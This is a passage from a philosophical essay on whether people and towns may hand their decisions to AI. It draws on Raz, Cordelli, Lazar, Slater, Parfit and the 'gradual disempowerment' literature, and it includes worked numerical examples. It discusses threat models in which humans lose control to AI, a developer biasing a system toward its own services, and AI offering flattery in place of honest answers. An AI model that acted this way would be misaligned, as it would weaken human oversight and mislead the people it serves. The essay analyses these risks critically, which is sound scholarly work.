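Placani also cites Martin, who objects that Raz's conditions make people keep reassessing the reasons that pre-emption is supposed to exclude. The cumulative test need not make this worse, even though each new deferral changes the comparison for all the others, because Raz held that a directive excludes only reasons within its jurisdiction. A ruling on a pension fund replaces the person's reasons about funds. The fact that she has already deferred on 40 other matters is not one of those reasons, so she can act on it without reopening the question of which fund is best. She does have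 to keep count of her deferrals, and Quigley's account of obedience as a habit suggests that this is not easy.

### Whether the condition has room for it

A critic could accept that the total matters and still deny that Raz's theory takes it into account. The independence condition applies to one matter at a time, and the number of decisions a person has handed over isn't a fact about any single matter, such as pensions.

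One answer is that the condition depends on what deciding for herself is worth to the yacht club member, which can depend on the rest of her life. She might care about the rule on water toys because the board has already settled everything else. On this reading, the forty-first deferral fails the condition as Raz wrote it, without an added clause about totals. This seems to me the natural way to read the condition together with the remark about "too many of our decisions".

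This view stretches the idea of a matter, however. The forty-first deferral fails only because forty others came before it, and it would have passed had it come earlier. To know the limits of an authority's jurisdiction, one would have to look at each subject's past deferrals as well as the authority's competence.

The total can also count through the requirement that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani separates believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. She cites Bratman's example of a person who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but checks it before acting on that belief, because so much depends on it. A person might likewise believe that the AI system is right nine times in ten. She could reasonably act on this belief for one kind of decision but refuse to rest her whole life on it, although her evidence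 is the same. This argument works even if sovereignty has no value. But more checking would answer it, even though no amount of checking would restore her authorship.

Finally, Placani notes that Raz said in 2010 that his two conditions are not always sufficient for legitimacy and that other moral considerations may have to be taken into account. Excessive deference could be one of these. That would protect the person from handing over everything, but the limit on total deference would then come from a separate requirement, which would need a justification that the service conception doesn't supply.

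### Would the system tell her to stop?

The system in the example works from the person's own reasons. If one of them is that she should not defer too much, one might expect the system to leave the forty-first question for her to decide.

Whether the service conception can count the total depends on how narrowly one reads the dependence thesis. In the wording Placani quotes, directives should rest on reasons relevant to people's "action in the circumstances covered by the directive". When a person asks which pension fund to choose, the relevant reasons are fees, risk and her planned retirement date. The number of other decisions she has handed over doesn't affect which fund is best. A system could therefore satisfy the thesis a hundred times without ever mentioning that number. If she used a hundred separate systems, none of them would have that information. To warn her, a system would need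 a record of all her deferrals, including those to her accountant and her employer, and it would have to advise her on whether to defer as well as on what to do.

Suppose such a system advises her to stop at 40, and she does. She gains 20 units instead of losing 25. But she has also deferred on how much of her life to run herself. If this counts as one more matter, the loss from it is 81/80 of a unit, and deferring is well worth it. It is hard to believe that it counts as only one, since it determines how many other matters she defers on. She has the final say on 60 kinds of decision, but only because she accepted the system's advice to keep them.

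In the middle range, where nothing determines whether she should stop, the system has no correct answer to give. If it named 40 as the limit, it would present an open choice as a finding. The accurate advice would be that the first few deferrals are fine, that handing over nearly everything is not, and that she has to choose where to stop in between.

The designers could also have the system steer her without telling her, for instance by making "decide for yourself" the default after a certain number of questions. On Enoch's account this would be a nudge, and she would keep making her own decisions partly because someone else had arranged it. This might still be better than letting her drift into full deferral, but it would weaken the link between choice and outcome that gives deciding for herself part of its value.

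A system can do more than settle a question or refuse to answer it. Enoch mentions boosting, which means improving people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, and thinks autonomy may be fully present when this is done well. Lange likewise thinks his rule provides an argument for meaningful human oversight, based on the quality of users' beliefs. The person gained little by weighing the system's bare answers, but she could gain more from explanations if they made her a better judge.

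Suppose that the system's explanations raise her accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent on every kind of decision she keeps, without reducing her authorship. Handing over a decision then brings only half a unit more than keeping it, and the cumulative test limits her to 20 deferrals instead of 40. She gets 82 right answers and suffers a loss worth one right answer. Without the explanations, she would have stopped at 40 deferrals, with 78 right answers and a loss worth four. The better the system explains, the fewer decisions she has reason to hand over. But full deferral would still give her 90 right answers, so a company that judged its system only by how often its users were right would want her to hand over everything.

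## The view that a self-governing public needs a separate test

Even the cumulative test weighs the loss of self-government against the gain from better decisions, so a large enough gain could always outweigh the loss. Some political philosophers think this is the wrong way to judge what happens to a public. A town's residents are affected by how good its decisions are, but they also have a standing as the people who rule there, and they can lose that standing even as every decision improves. This loss wouldn't show up in a count of right answers, so these philosophers want a separate test of whether the public still governs itself.

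The fullest argument for this view is about outsourcing to private firms. In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli argues that a government that has privatised widely cannot rule legitimately, however good its services are.

### From single contracts to the whole state

Cordelli mainly criticises the practice of judging privatisation one function at a time, which the philosopher Joseph Heath defends. According to *Repoliticizing Privatization* (2023), Heath judges each case by the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A town that followed him would apply this criterion to refuse collection, then to parking, then to housing benefit.

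Cordelli (2024), in *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics*, objects that this method misses problems that come from the scale of outsourcing rather than from any one contract. The more a government outsources, the more it depends on firms for essential tasks and the less it can resist their pressure, especially if they also hire away its skilled staff with higher salaries. It also loses control, because a government that no longer does the work lacks the information about costs and results that it needs to choose good contractors and hold them to their terms. She also expects civic vigilance to decline, because people come to care about public institutions mostly by dealing with them, and they pay less attention to politics if they deal with firms instead.

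*Repoliticizing Privatization* reaches a similar conclusion from within Heath's approach, arguing that anyone who applies it consistently must eventually ask how privatisation affects the state's ability to make improvements later. That question would cover privatisation's total effect without a separate test, much as the cumulative test does for one person. But Cordelli sees a harm other than lost efficiency. She writes that privatisation transforms "the identity of government" (quoted in Maffettone 2024, *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*).

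Her reason comes from Kant's account of what a state is for. Without a state, a person who claims a field or a debt is only imposing his own judgement on his neighbour. A state solves this problem if its officials decide in the name of everyone, which Kantians call acting on an omnilateral will. If the state lets a firm decide who gets housing benefit, it recreates the problem, because the claimant is again subject to one private party's judgement.

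### Conditions for a valid delegation

Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a critical review of the book, sets out three conditions that Cordelli places on anyone who exercises discretion for the public:

- **Authorization:** the public's mandate must be valid.
- **Representation:** whoever holds the discretion must use it in the public's name.
- **Domain:** the decisions must carry out the public's shared will and stay within the power it delegated.

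Cordelli's example of a failure is WorkOpts, a firm that delivered welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10 per cent of them in jobs, and its parent company required a profit of 8 per cent. Caseworkers had far less time for each person as a result. Cordelli accepts that the managers met the contracts on paper. But they failed the representation condition, because they made their decisions partly for the sake of profit, which was not a reason they could act on in the public's name. They also failed the domain condition, because they came to treat efficiency as the purpose of the service.

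Cordelli's reply describes a hypothetical case with no bad results. Lawmakers have a mandate to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. Donors promise them future benefits for passing a law with the same content, and they pass it for that reason. The law creates the jobs, and the donors never provide the benefits. Cordelli holds that the lawmakers carried out the donors' will, not the citizens', even though the citizens got what they had asked for. If she is right, even a perfect record of results can't establish that a public is governing itself.

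A single contract can fail either of these conditions. The total amount of contracting matters for authorization because Cordelli thinks a people cannot validly give away its capacity to rule. This resembles Raz's view that a promise to be a slave does not bind, but Cordelli applies it to a gradual process. As Volokh explains Cordelli's argument, officials who stop performing a function forget how to do it, then struggle to oversee those who do, and finally have to hire other firms for the oversight. Contractors also gain a motive to spend money on political influence, which makes citizens' opportunities less equal.

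Cordelli allows that individual contracts may be fine until it is sufficiently likely that the public will abdicate. After that, each further contract may be wrong, whatever function it covers. A contract to cut the grass in the parks could then be wrong because of everything the town had already outsourced. The contract could also fail the cumulative test, but because the town had made a bad bargain, whereas Cordelli thinks the town had no moral power to make the bargain at all, even by a majority vote.

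### What the critics dispute

Volokh's main reply is that a government can write whatever it likes into a contract, including public hearings, duties of loyalty and limits on profit targets. He imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat that trains civil servants and rents them to public agencies, where they wear the agency's uniform, follow its orders and have the same job protection as other staff. The company makes a profit only because it trains them cheaply. This arrangement seems to meet all of Cordelli's conditions, but Volokh expects her to answer that such a company is no longer private in the sense that matters. He thinks this answer turns her theory into an argument against badly designed outsourcing.

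The example shows that private ownership need not be the problem. But the agency in it hasn't deferred to anyone, since its own managers still decide what the rented staff do. The example is therefore weak evidence about a government that defers to someone else's judgement.

Volokh also doubts that a government must be able to do a job in order to check it. He can tell whether painters have done his house well without being able to paint one. He notes that Cordelli makes a similar point when she argues that a citizen can recognise a biased history syllabus without being able to write a good one. This helps less when the results are not yet visible. The quality of a flood plan, for example, may not show for thirty years, and until then only someone who understands flood planning can judge it.

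Maffettone is more concerned with what citizens get, so he would ask what a town gains and loses under a given market structure. He suggests that people seeking a benefit might have more power if they could choose among twenty competing firms than if the government assessed them. He also fears that ordinary citizens' oversight of officials could make his life considerably worse. Cordelli replies that a choice of firms makes abuse easier to escape but still leaves people dependent on a private will, just as someone who lives on charity remains dependent with ten benefactors instead of one. She refuses to trade self-government for better outcomes. She thinks we would choose a democracy even if an enlightened dictator made better decisions, and she hopes Maffettone agrees, but her example offers no further argument to a reader who would choose the dictator.

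Other critics accept more of Cordelli's view. Herzog (2023), in *Is the privatization of state functions always, and only intrinsically, wrong?*, is not convinced that private institutions always fail to carry out the public's will, and she thinks many cases of privatisation are wrong for several reasons. This makes real cases poor evidence for Cordelli's theory, because a cruel private prison is wrong on almost any theory. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by public officials faces similar problems of legitimacy, which suggests that a town could lose control to its own permanent staff. Cordelli would let experts keep drafting the rules but have juries of citizens, chosen by lot, veto those that ignore points raised at public hearings.

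### The council and its AI system

The town council that defers to AI is a cleaner test than a prison, because we assume that deferring raises its share of correct decisions from 70% to 90%.

Cordelli's problem of control applies directly here. Suppose that when the council first defers to the system, its officers would catch and correct 80 per cent of the system's mistakes. Suppose also that this share falls steadily to zero as the council hands over all hundred kinds of decision, because officers who no longer decide anything forget how to check. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the officers never overturn a right answer.

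After 50 handovers, the town can expect 82 right decisions. The council gets 35 right by itself, the system gets 45 right, and the officers correct two of the system's five mistakes. After 100 handovers, it can expect 90, with the officers correcting none of the system's ten mistakes. If the council had judged each handover as if it were the only one, it would have expected about 98 and been disappointed. But each handover still raises the expected number of right decisions, even the last, which adds about 0.12.

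The town has lost all its ability to check the system, and the count never justified an end to deferring. With less favorable figures, it would have justified stopping at some point, but only because mistakes were accumulating. Cordelli would object to the loss of control even if there were no mistakes to catch.

Her argument about private interests applies less well to AI, because an AI system may have no interests of its own, whereas WorkOpts had to make a profit. Cordelli accepts that rule by a robot or computer would seem compatible with freedom from domination, provided the machine isn't an agent. She concludes that freedom from domination is not enough. She borrows Kant's idea of "rightful honor", which requires people to refuse to become mere means to others' ends, and she takes it to require citizens to play an active part in shaping their laws. That requirement could apply to the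 residents even if nobody's private will has replaced theirs.

A system without interests also doesn't clearly satisfy her representation condition. On the account Volokh sets out, someone who acts in the public's name must act intentionally and for reasons that the public's mandate allows. A system with no intentions fails the first requirement, and one with its own aims might fail the second. The council could answer that the system is only a tool, and that it is the councillors who represent the public when they adopt its advice for the town's sake. This is plausible if they consider the advice before adopting it, but much less so if the system's answers take effect automatically.

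The system's developer, however, may well have private interests. It has investors and other customers, and could build in a slight preference for plans that require more of its services. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that the people who design or deploy a system hold the power if they effectively control it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and too widely for anyone to control, he thinks the system may itself exercise power. The town could therefore be subject to the developer's will on some matters and to nobody's will on others, and its officers might not be able to tell which matters are which.

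Volokh's remedy would partly help here. The council could require audits and a right to switch suppliers, or the town could build and run its own system. Public ownership would remove the developer's private interest. But it would not restore the officers' lost skills, and the residents would still have handed all their decisions to a machine.

### Who may hold the power

Lazar's three standards help separate these complaints. His "what" standard says that power should serve justified ends, as the council's system is assumed to do. His "how" standard says that those who exercise power should follow proper procedures. For example, those who govern should treat like cases alike, explain their decisions and let people contest them. His "who" standard says that power should be held by people with the authority to exercise it.

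The "who" standard becomes more demanding as deferrals accumulate. Lazar measures power partly by its scope, or how much of a person's life it covers. A system that sets library hours has very little scope, but each further handover increases it, even if no single decision affects anyone more than before. He also holds that, other things equal, the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more it matters that the authority to govern it comes from them. A supplier might therefore need little more than a contract to set library hours but a much stronger mandate to run the town, and checking the purpose of each handover would not reveal that difference.

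Lazar thinks the complaint can arise even without a large number of deferrals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose a contact-tracing protocol that protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance, but objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. If he is right, a single important decision can fail the "who" standard.

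Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, describes a gradual handover much like the council's. A system called Landru proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than their politicians' own, and the politicians begin to adopt them. When one politician later departs from Landru's advice, with bad results, the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide all policy. Landru continues to draw on their wishes and values.

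Slater thinks this society lacks authorization, which requires the public itself to make certain decisions. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without being asked. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have asked for the same furniture a week later. If he had given the assistant broad permission to make such decisions, he would have no complaint against her, but he might still feel that something was missing because he hadn't made the decision himself.

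The citizens authorized Landru in their referendum, but on Slater's account one vote is not enough to make them autonomous. He treats autonomy as a property that a person or group has over a long period. It comes in degrees, and the public must make enough important decisions to reach the threshold. He mentions a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, and although he sets no minimum interval, he says the public needs more than an occasional say. The public must also understand some of the reasons for the policies it approves, so he thinks such a system must be able to explain itself, at least to some citizens who can explain it to the rest.

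On this test, the council could defer on most of its hundred kinds of decision, provided residents still decided enough of the important ones, such as the budget. Slater would accept a vote to ratify the system's draft. It is less clear that such votes would count for much if residents approved every draft because the last twenty had turned out well. They would be informed and would vote regularly, but their approval would depend on the system's record. A town could pass either Slater's test or Cordelli's and fail the other, because Slater's threshold concerns what the public still decides, while Cordelli's argument about control concerns what it is still able to do.

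### How a defender of Raz can answer

Rondel objects in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception has no room for fair procedures. If authority depends on sound results, he argues, an election has the same authority as a highly accurate anonymous poll that leads to the same decisions. A public could also justifiably abolish democracy as soon as more competent rulers were available, and the council's AI system is such a ruler. Rondel also points to the many citizens who have never voted for a winning party. They presumably think every election produced the wrong result, yet they can accept the outcomes as binding because the procedure was fair.

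Raz had anticipated this. In a passage Rondel quotes, he wrote that a duty to obey whoever the majority elects "is no problem for the service conception", because any such duty would be one of the reasons that a legitimate authority helps people act on. He also allowed that some democratic governments may have a special claim to authority because they express people's standing as free agents, and that the value of taking part may justify accepting somewhat worse decisions.

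A defender of Raz can build on this. If it is valuable for the residents to rule their own town, they have a reason to do so, and the defender can use the independence condition to weigh that reason against the 20 extra right decisions. If ruling themselves is worth more to them than those decisions, the system has no authority over the town's affairs as a whole. The service conception would then yield Cordelli's verdict without a separate test.

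According to a note by Rondel, Raz denied that the independence condition applies to political authorities, but the defender could use the normal justification thesis instead. The defender would argue that residents who follow the system on everything conform worse to their reason to rule themselves, because nobody else can do that for them. This seems to work, but the defender must say whose reason it is. A resident who loses a vote has not decided the matter for herself, and in a town of 10,000 voters, one vote rarely decides the outcome. So either the town as a group has reasons of its own, or each resident has a reason to live in a town that governs itself.

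Rondel grants that Raz can count fairness and political equality among the goods that an authority helps to secure, but he would still object. He thinks a fair vote gives a decision some authority even when the decision doesn't help people act on their reasons, which Raz's account rules out.

### One reason among others, or a precondition

With this reply, the defender of Raz can agree that the council went too far. The two sides still disagree about whether full deferral would have been right if the improvement had been larger.

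Suppose governing itself is worth as much to the town as 30 right decisions. Then a gain of 20 would not justify deferring to the system on everything. But if the council got only 50 decisions right on its own and the system got 95, full deferral would add 45 right decisions, and the defender of Raz would have to recommend it. For Cordelli, self-government is a precondition of legitimate rule, so no gain would justify full deferral.

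Failing governments are the hardest cases for Cordelli. Maffettone notes that she sees a possible case for delegating some responsibilities to the private sector when state institutions are corrupt or work very badly. One would expect this if self-government were one reason among others. But Cordelli can treat such delegation as temporary, since she already holds that private bodies in a privatised state have only provisional permission to act, on condition that they are committed to ending the arrangement. On this view, a town whose council had collapsed could let an AI system run its affairs while it trained new officers and prepared elections. If self-government were only one reason to be weighed, the town could keep the system for as long as it did better, without ever preparing for an election.

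The weighing view also has a difficulty, because it must explain where the figure of 30 comes from. Raz thinks people can be wrong about their own reasons, so a good enough system might discover that self-government is worth only 15 right decisions to the residents. It would then have authority over everything, including residents who were sure the figure was too low. Someone who thinks self-government is a precondition can say that the residents must decide for themselves how much it matters, but they will have to decide by a vote, and the majority will impose its answer on the rest. Volokh makes this kind of objection to Cordelli's whole theory, arguing that each of her remedies for one-sided rule introduces more of it.

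Lazar takes a position in between. He thinks the good that power does might override the objections to it, but that only proper procedures and authority can fully answer them. The town with the collapsed council might then be right both to accept the system and to keep objecting to it. This view fits the emergency better than either of the others, though it doesn't specify how much good is enough to override the objections.

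A harder case for all of them is a town whose residents read the system's reasons every year and vote, by a clear majority, to follow it on everything. The town seems to meet Slater's conditions of regular and informed votes. A defender of Raz would ask how much ruling themselves is worth to these residents compared with getting better decisions. Cordelli would deny that they have the power to make this choice if it amounts to abdication. On her account of control, whether it does depends largely on whether the town could still run itself if residents voted to stop following the system.

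## The view that the harm falls between people

Each test so far applies to a single decision-maker, either a person or a council. But a thousand residents could each pass the cumulative test and keep most of their decisions, yet together lose control of their town. On this view, nobody abdicates, and the harm comes from what everyone's deferrals do to something they share.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen with AI. The paper is about the long-term risk to humanity, not the theory of authority, but the process it describes is a loss of self-government. That process requires only that many people and firms each do what works best for them, not a plot by machines or their makers.

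### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. This is partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but they think the larger reason is that these systems have always depended on human work and thought. In the United States, around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its taxpayers productive, and an army of human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology used to have limits, because it needed living followers to spread it. People rarely notice that this dependence protects them, because they have never been without it.

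AI then replaces human participation piece by piece. A firm lets a system choose its suppliers and later its staff, and a ministry lets one draft its rules. Each change may well be an improvement, but each also makes the institution a little less dependent on people. Some people lose influence without deferring to AI themselves. A clerk whose employer now relies on a system's judgement has lost the power to strike, even though she made all her own decisions.

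Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers giving way to AI because refusing brings an immediate economic disadvantage, not because anyone wants to surrender authority. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it if a firm later decides to return the work to humans.

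The usual ways of correcting institutions also weaken. A strike works if the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works partly because the police might sympathise. People who lose their wages can ask the state to redistribute the profits of AI, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it makes up for the failure of one institution by relying more on another that is under the same pressure.

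The process can therefore advance far before any individual resembles the person in Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), who outsources decisions until making her own seems illogical. It may not require independent AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will first lose influence to teams of humans and AI whose work departs from human values.

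The historical evidence for this is thin. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison further and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Citizens there do lack political influence, which is better evidence for the argument. Norway, however, has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so institutions that were strong before the money arrived may survive it.

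### A thousand residents

Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents hands over to AI twelve of her hundred kinds of decision. On the curve used earlier, she gains 12 units and loses 1.8 in authorship, for a net gain of about 10. But each resident who defers also lowers a shared good, the residents' influence over their council and employers, by 0.02 units for everyone in the town, including herself. That influence weakens a little whenever an AI system does work that used to require a person's judgement.

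| Residents who defer | Each one who defers | Each one who doesn't | Town in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.98 | −0.02 | −10 |
| 250 | +5 | −5 | −2,500 |
| 500 | 0 | −10 | −5,000 |
| 750 | −5 | −15 | −7,500 |
| 1,000 | −10 | – | −10,000 |

A resident gains 9.98 by deferring, however many others have already done so. Once more than 500 have deferred, even those who defer are worse off than if nobody had. The last holdout, at −19.98, would still be better off deferring.

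Competition makes holding out harder still. Suppose that every resident who defers also leaves each holdout a further 0.01 units worse off, perhaps by winning work from her. A resident who values making these decisions herself at 15 units more than her neighbours do refuses at first, because she would gain only 9.98 units by deferring. Once 503 neighbours have deferred, she would gain just over 15, and she gives in. The system at first failed the independence condition for her on these matters and now passes it, although neither the system nor her values have changed.

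### Which reasons are hers

If the only reasons that apply to a resident are her own interests, all thousand sets of deferrals are justified under the service conception. Each resident serves her interests better by following the system, whatever the others do, yet they all end up at −10. The cumulative test doesn't prevent this, because each resident defers only a dozen times, far below the 40 at which she would have had to stop.

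But Raz never limited a person's reasons to her interests. Her deferral benefits her by 10 units and harms the town by 20. If her reasons include what she owes her neighbours, she conforms to them less well by deferring, even if every answer she receives is right. This is as true of the first resident as of the thousandth, so the service conception can account for the harm without any test of the total, as long as the comparison includes the side effects of following the system as well as the quality of its answers.

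Whether she may defer still depends on how much she owes the others. She gains 9.98 units and the others lose 19.98 between them, so her deferral is unjustified only if she must give a neighbour's loss at least half the weight of her own. Many people think that they may favour themselves by more than that, at least in choosing a pension fund. If they are right, each resident may defer and the town still ends up at −10. In a city of 100,000 where each deferral harmed everybody by the same 0.02, she would have to refuse even if a stranger's loss counted for only one per cent of her own.

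A town could also ban these deferrals, which would leave everybody at 0 instead of −10. On the normal justification thesis, however, the ban would have no authority over a resident whose only reasons are her own interests, because she would do better still by breaking it while the others kept it. The ban's authority therefore also depends on reasons owed to others. A resident with such reasons already has reason not to defer, and the ban mainly gives her assurance that her neighbours won't defer either.

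### Deferrals that make no difference

The answer changes if the shared good collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. Suppose nothing happens until 600 residents have deferred, and then everyone loses 20 units. If all the residents defer, each again ends up at −10. But a resident who defers when 300 or 800 others have already done so harms nobody.

Deferral would do little damage if everyone could see the threshold. The 600th resident would gain 10 units by deferring but lose 20, so even a selfish person would not defer at that point, and neither would anyone after her. The town would settle at 599 deferrals with its shared good intact. A council that knew the threshold could decide which 599 residents may defer, and residents would do better to follow its decision than to guess. The danger arises when nobody can see the threshold, or when the loss is so gradual that no threshold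 exists.

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the standard example in 1984. As Julian Sanchez retells it, a thousand torturers each turn a dial that slightly increases the current in the machines of all one thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one dial makes, but together the dials cause severe pain. Parfit held that these torturers act just as wrongly as a thousand who each torture one victim. He offered two explanations. The first is that, if pain can get worse without the victim noticing, each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's pain, which is a large amount in total. This is the same calculation as multiplying the 0.02 units by 1,000 residents. The second is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself.

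Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that consequences can explain such cases without the appeal to sets. He begins with a factory owner whose waste poisons a stream and kills a girl who drinks from it. The wrong is easy to explain because she would have lived if he had kept the waste out of the stream. When many people contribute to a harm, Kagan argues, there must still be some point at which one more contribution makes things worse, and each contributor risks being the one who reaches it. In the town, suppose a resident thinks the number of others who defer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. She then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 600th to defer and triggering the collapse. The town would lose 20,000 units, so her deferral carries an expected loss of 20, the same as in the steady case.

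Kagan's argument works only while she is that uncertain. If she knows that 800 others already rely on the system, her chance of causing the collapse is zero, so she has no reason of this kind to refuse. The argument would then imply that the early deferrals are wrong but the late ones are permissible.

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky challenged the assumption that some single act must make the difference. She argued that some harms have vague boundaries, so a series of acts can lead from no harm to serious harm although no single act makes the harm worse. *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts her objections and calls Kagan's approach untenable. It also notes that some philosophers conclude instead that such cases are misfortunes in which nobody acts wrongly.

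Self-government looks like a good with vague boundaries. It is hard to believe that a town governs itself when 599 people rely on AI but not when 600 do. If Nefsky is right, then, there may be no single deferral that ends self-government, and the objection to a resident's deferral has to rest on what the residents do together rather than on a small chance that hers causes the collapse. Raz's service conception could include a reason not to take part in a harmful pattern among the reasons that apply to her, but it doesn't settle whether there is such a reason, since it takes people's reasons as given.

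Adding it would create new difficulties. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed one person's responsibility could easily be derived from the effects of a whole set of acts. For deferrals, it is unclear even which acts belong to the set. A radiologist who relies on AI to read scans and a voter who takes her opinions from it both reduce the need for human judgement, but the voter's deferral seems much more dangerous to self-government. The radiologist's deferral also does some good, unlike turning a torturer's dial. Banning every deferral that contributes to the pattern would rule out much of what makes AI useful.

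### Whether people were ever in charge

The economist Tyler Cowen questioned the disempowerment argument's premise that humans have control to lose. In a response quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Cowen asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?"

Mowshowitz replies that no single body was in control, but that people's preferences and decisions, though weighted very unequally, were still the main influence on what happened. Institutions that failed people badly enough eventually broke down, because they needed people to keep them going. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say only that institutions satisfy people to some degree, not that they are just. Cowen's doubt may even strengthen the worry, because someone who thinks governments have only ever served people under pressure has more reason to fear the end of that pressure than someone who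 trusts their goodwill.

The objection is stronger against the claim that the town is losing self-government. If its residents never directed their affairs by their own judgement, and merely had employers and officials who needed them, then they are losing bargaining power, which is serious but is not the same as giving up self-government.

Cowen also doubted that AI systems in rival countries would collude against people, and expected them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't involve collusion. The thousand-resident case doesn't involve it either, and the trouble there arises because everyone acts separately.

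### Whether people could stop it

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he calls very rough. He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. To avoid permanent dependence on the state, he suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns. People would then depend on the state less than they would with yearly payments, but they would still need it to protect their property, and those without wages would have nothing to fall back on if it didn't.

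Davidson also thinks coordination would be feasible. A few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. He can't see how these leaders would lose power unless AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursuing aims people didn't intend. He guesses that everybody losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

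In making his main objection, however, he concedes a great deal about self-government. He finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while the owners and controllers of AI kept theirs. A town run by a few distant executives has lost its self-government just as surely as one run by machines. The coordination he describes would protect those executives, who might have little reason to restore the residents' influence.

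Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects ordinary people to resist. He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and portray the public as passive. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who struck for limits on AI in 2023. Unlike earlier displaced workers, many of those now affected are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives.

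This is a fair criticism of the thousand-resident case, in which people watch their town decline without changing their behaviour. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes and protests but argue that AI will make them less effective. Jedlička's examples don't settle whether it will. He grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The screenwriters had power because studios needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of dependence. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see.

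Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China controls its companies more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues fear these differences would not last. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least influence. The countries that held back would then be in the same position as the town's last holdouts.

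### Whether AI could guard against it

Davidson's most hopeful suggestion is that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. A resident with such a system could follow the council's business far better than she can now, and a thousand of these systems might negotiate the limit on deferrals that the residents failed to agree on. In the example, a system that lowered the shared harm of each deferral from 0.02 units to less than 0.01 would turn the town's loss into a gain.

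In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit asks whose interests these systems would serve. He thinks the most capable systems will probably come from powerful companies or governments, and that weaker AI will have changed those institutions' incentives by then, so an ordinary person can't assume the system on her phone is loyal to her. Davidson, arguing against himself, imagines companies that stop offering honest AI on some subjects because customers prefer flattery and honest answers make the companies look bad. He finds this coherent but doubts the commercial pressure against honesty would be that strong.

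He also asks why handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad at all, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and he thinks refusing might be a grave mistake. This argument extends the case for full deferral to a whole civilisation, and it has the same weakness.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They hold that disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. By that standard, a town in which everyone relied on AI might still govern itself, provided its residents could act together to change course. Each resident's ability to stop using the system on her own would matter much less, since one resident who stops adds only 0.02 units to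 the shared good and gives up 10.

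## Whether every step can be right and the result wrong

The defender of full deferral and the advocate of the cumulative test disagree about the hundred deferrals, but both assume that if a person ends up worse off than she began, at least one of her steps made her worse off. The defender finds no such step and concludes that the deferrals are fine taken together. The advocate traces the damage to the steps after the fortieth. A well-known puzzle about rational choice challenges their shared assumption. It involves only one chooser, so other people's actions can't explain the result.

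### Quinn's self-torturer

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current so little that he can't feel the difference from the one before. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the high ones cause excruciating pain. Once a week he may try all the settings. He then goes back to the one he was on and decides whether to move up by one. If he does, he receives $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

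Every week the move looks worth making, because he will feel no worse and will be richer. If he makes it every week, he reaches the top after about nineteen years with $10 million. By then he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to 0.

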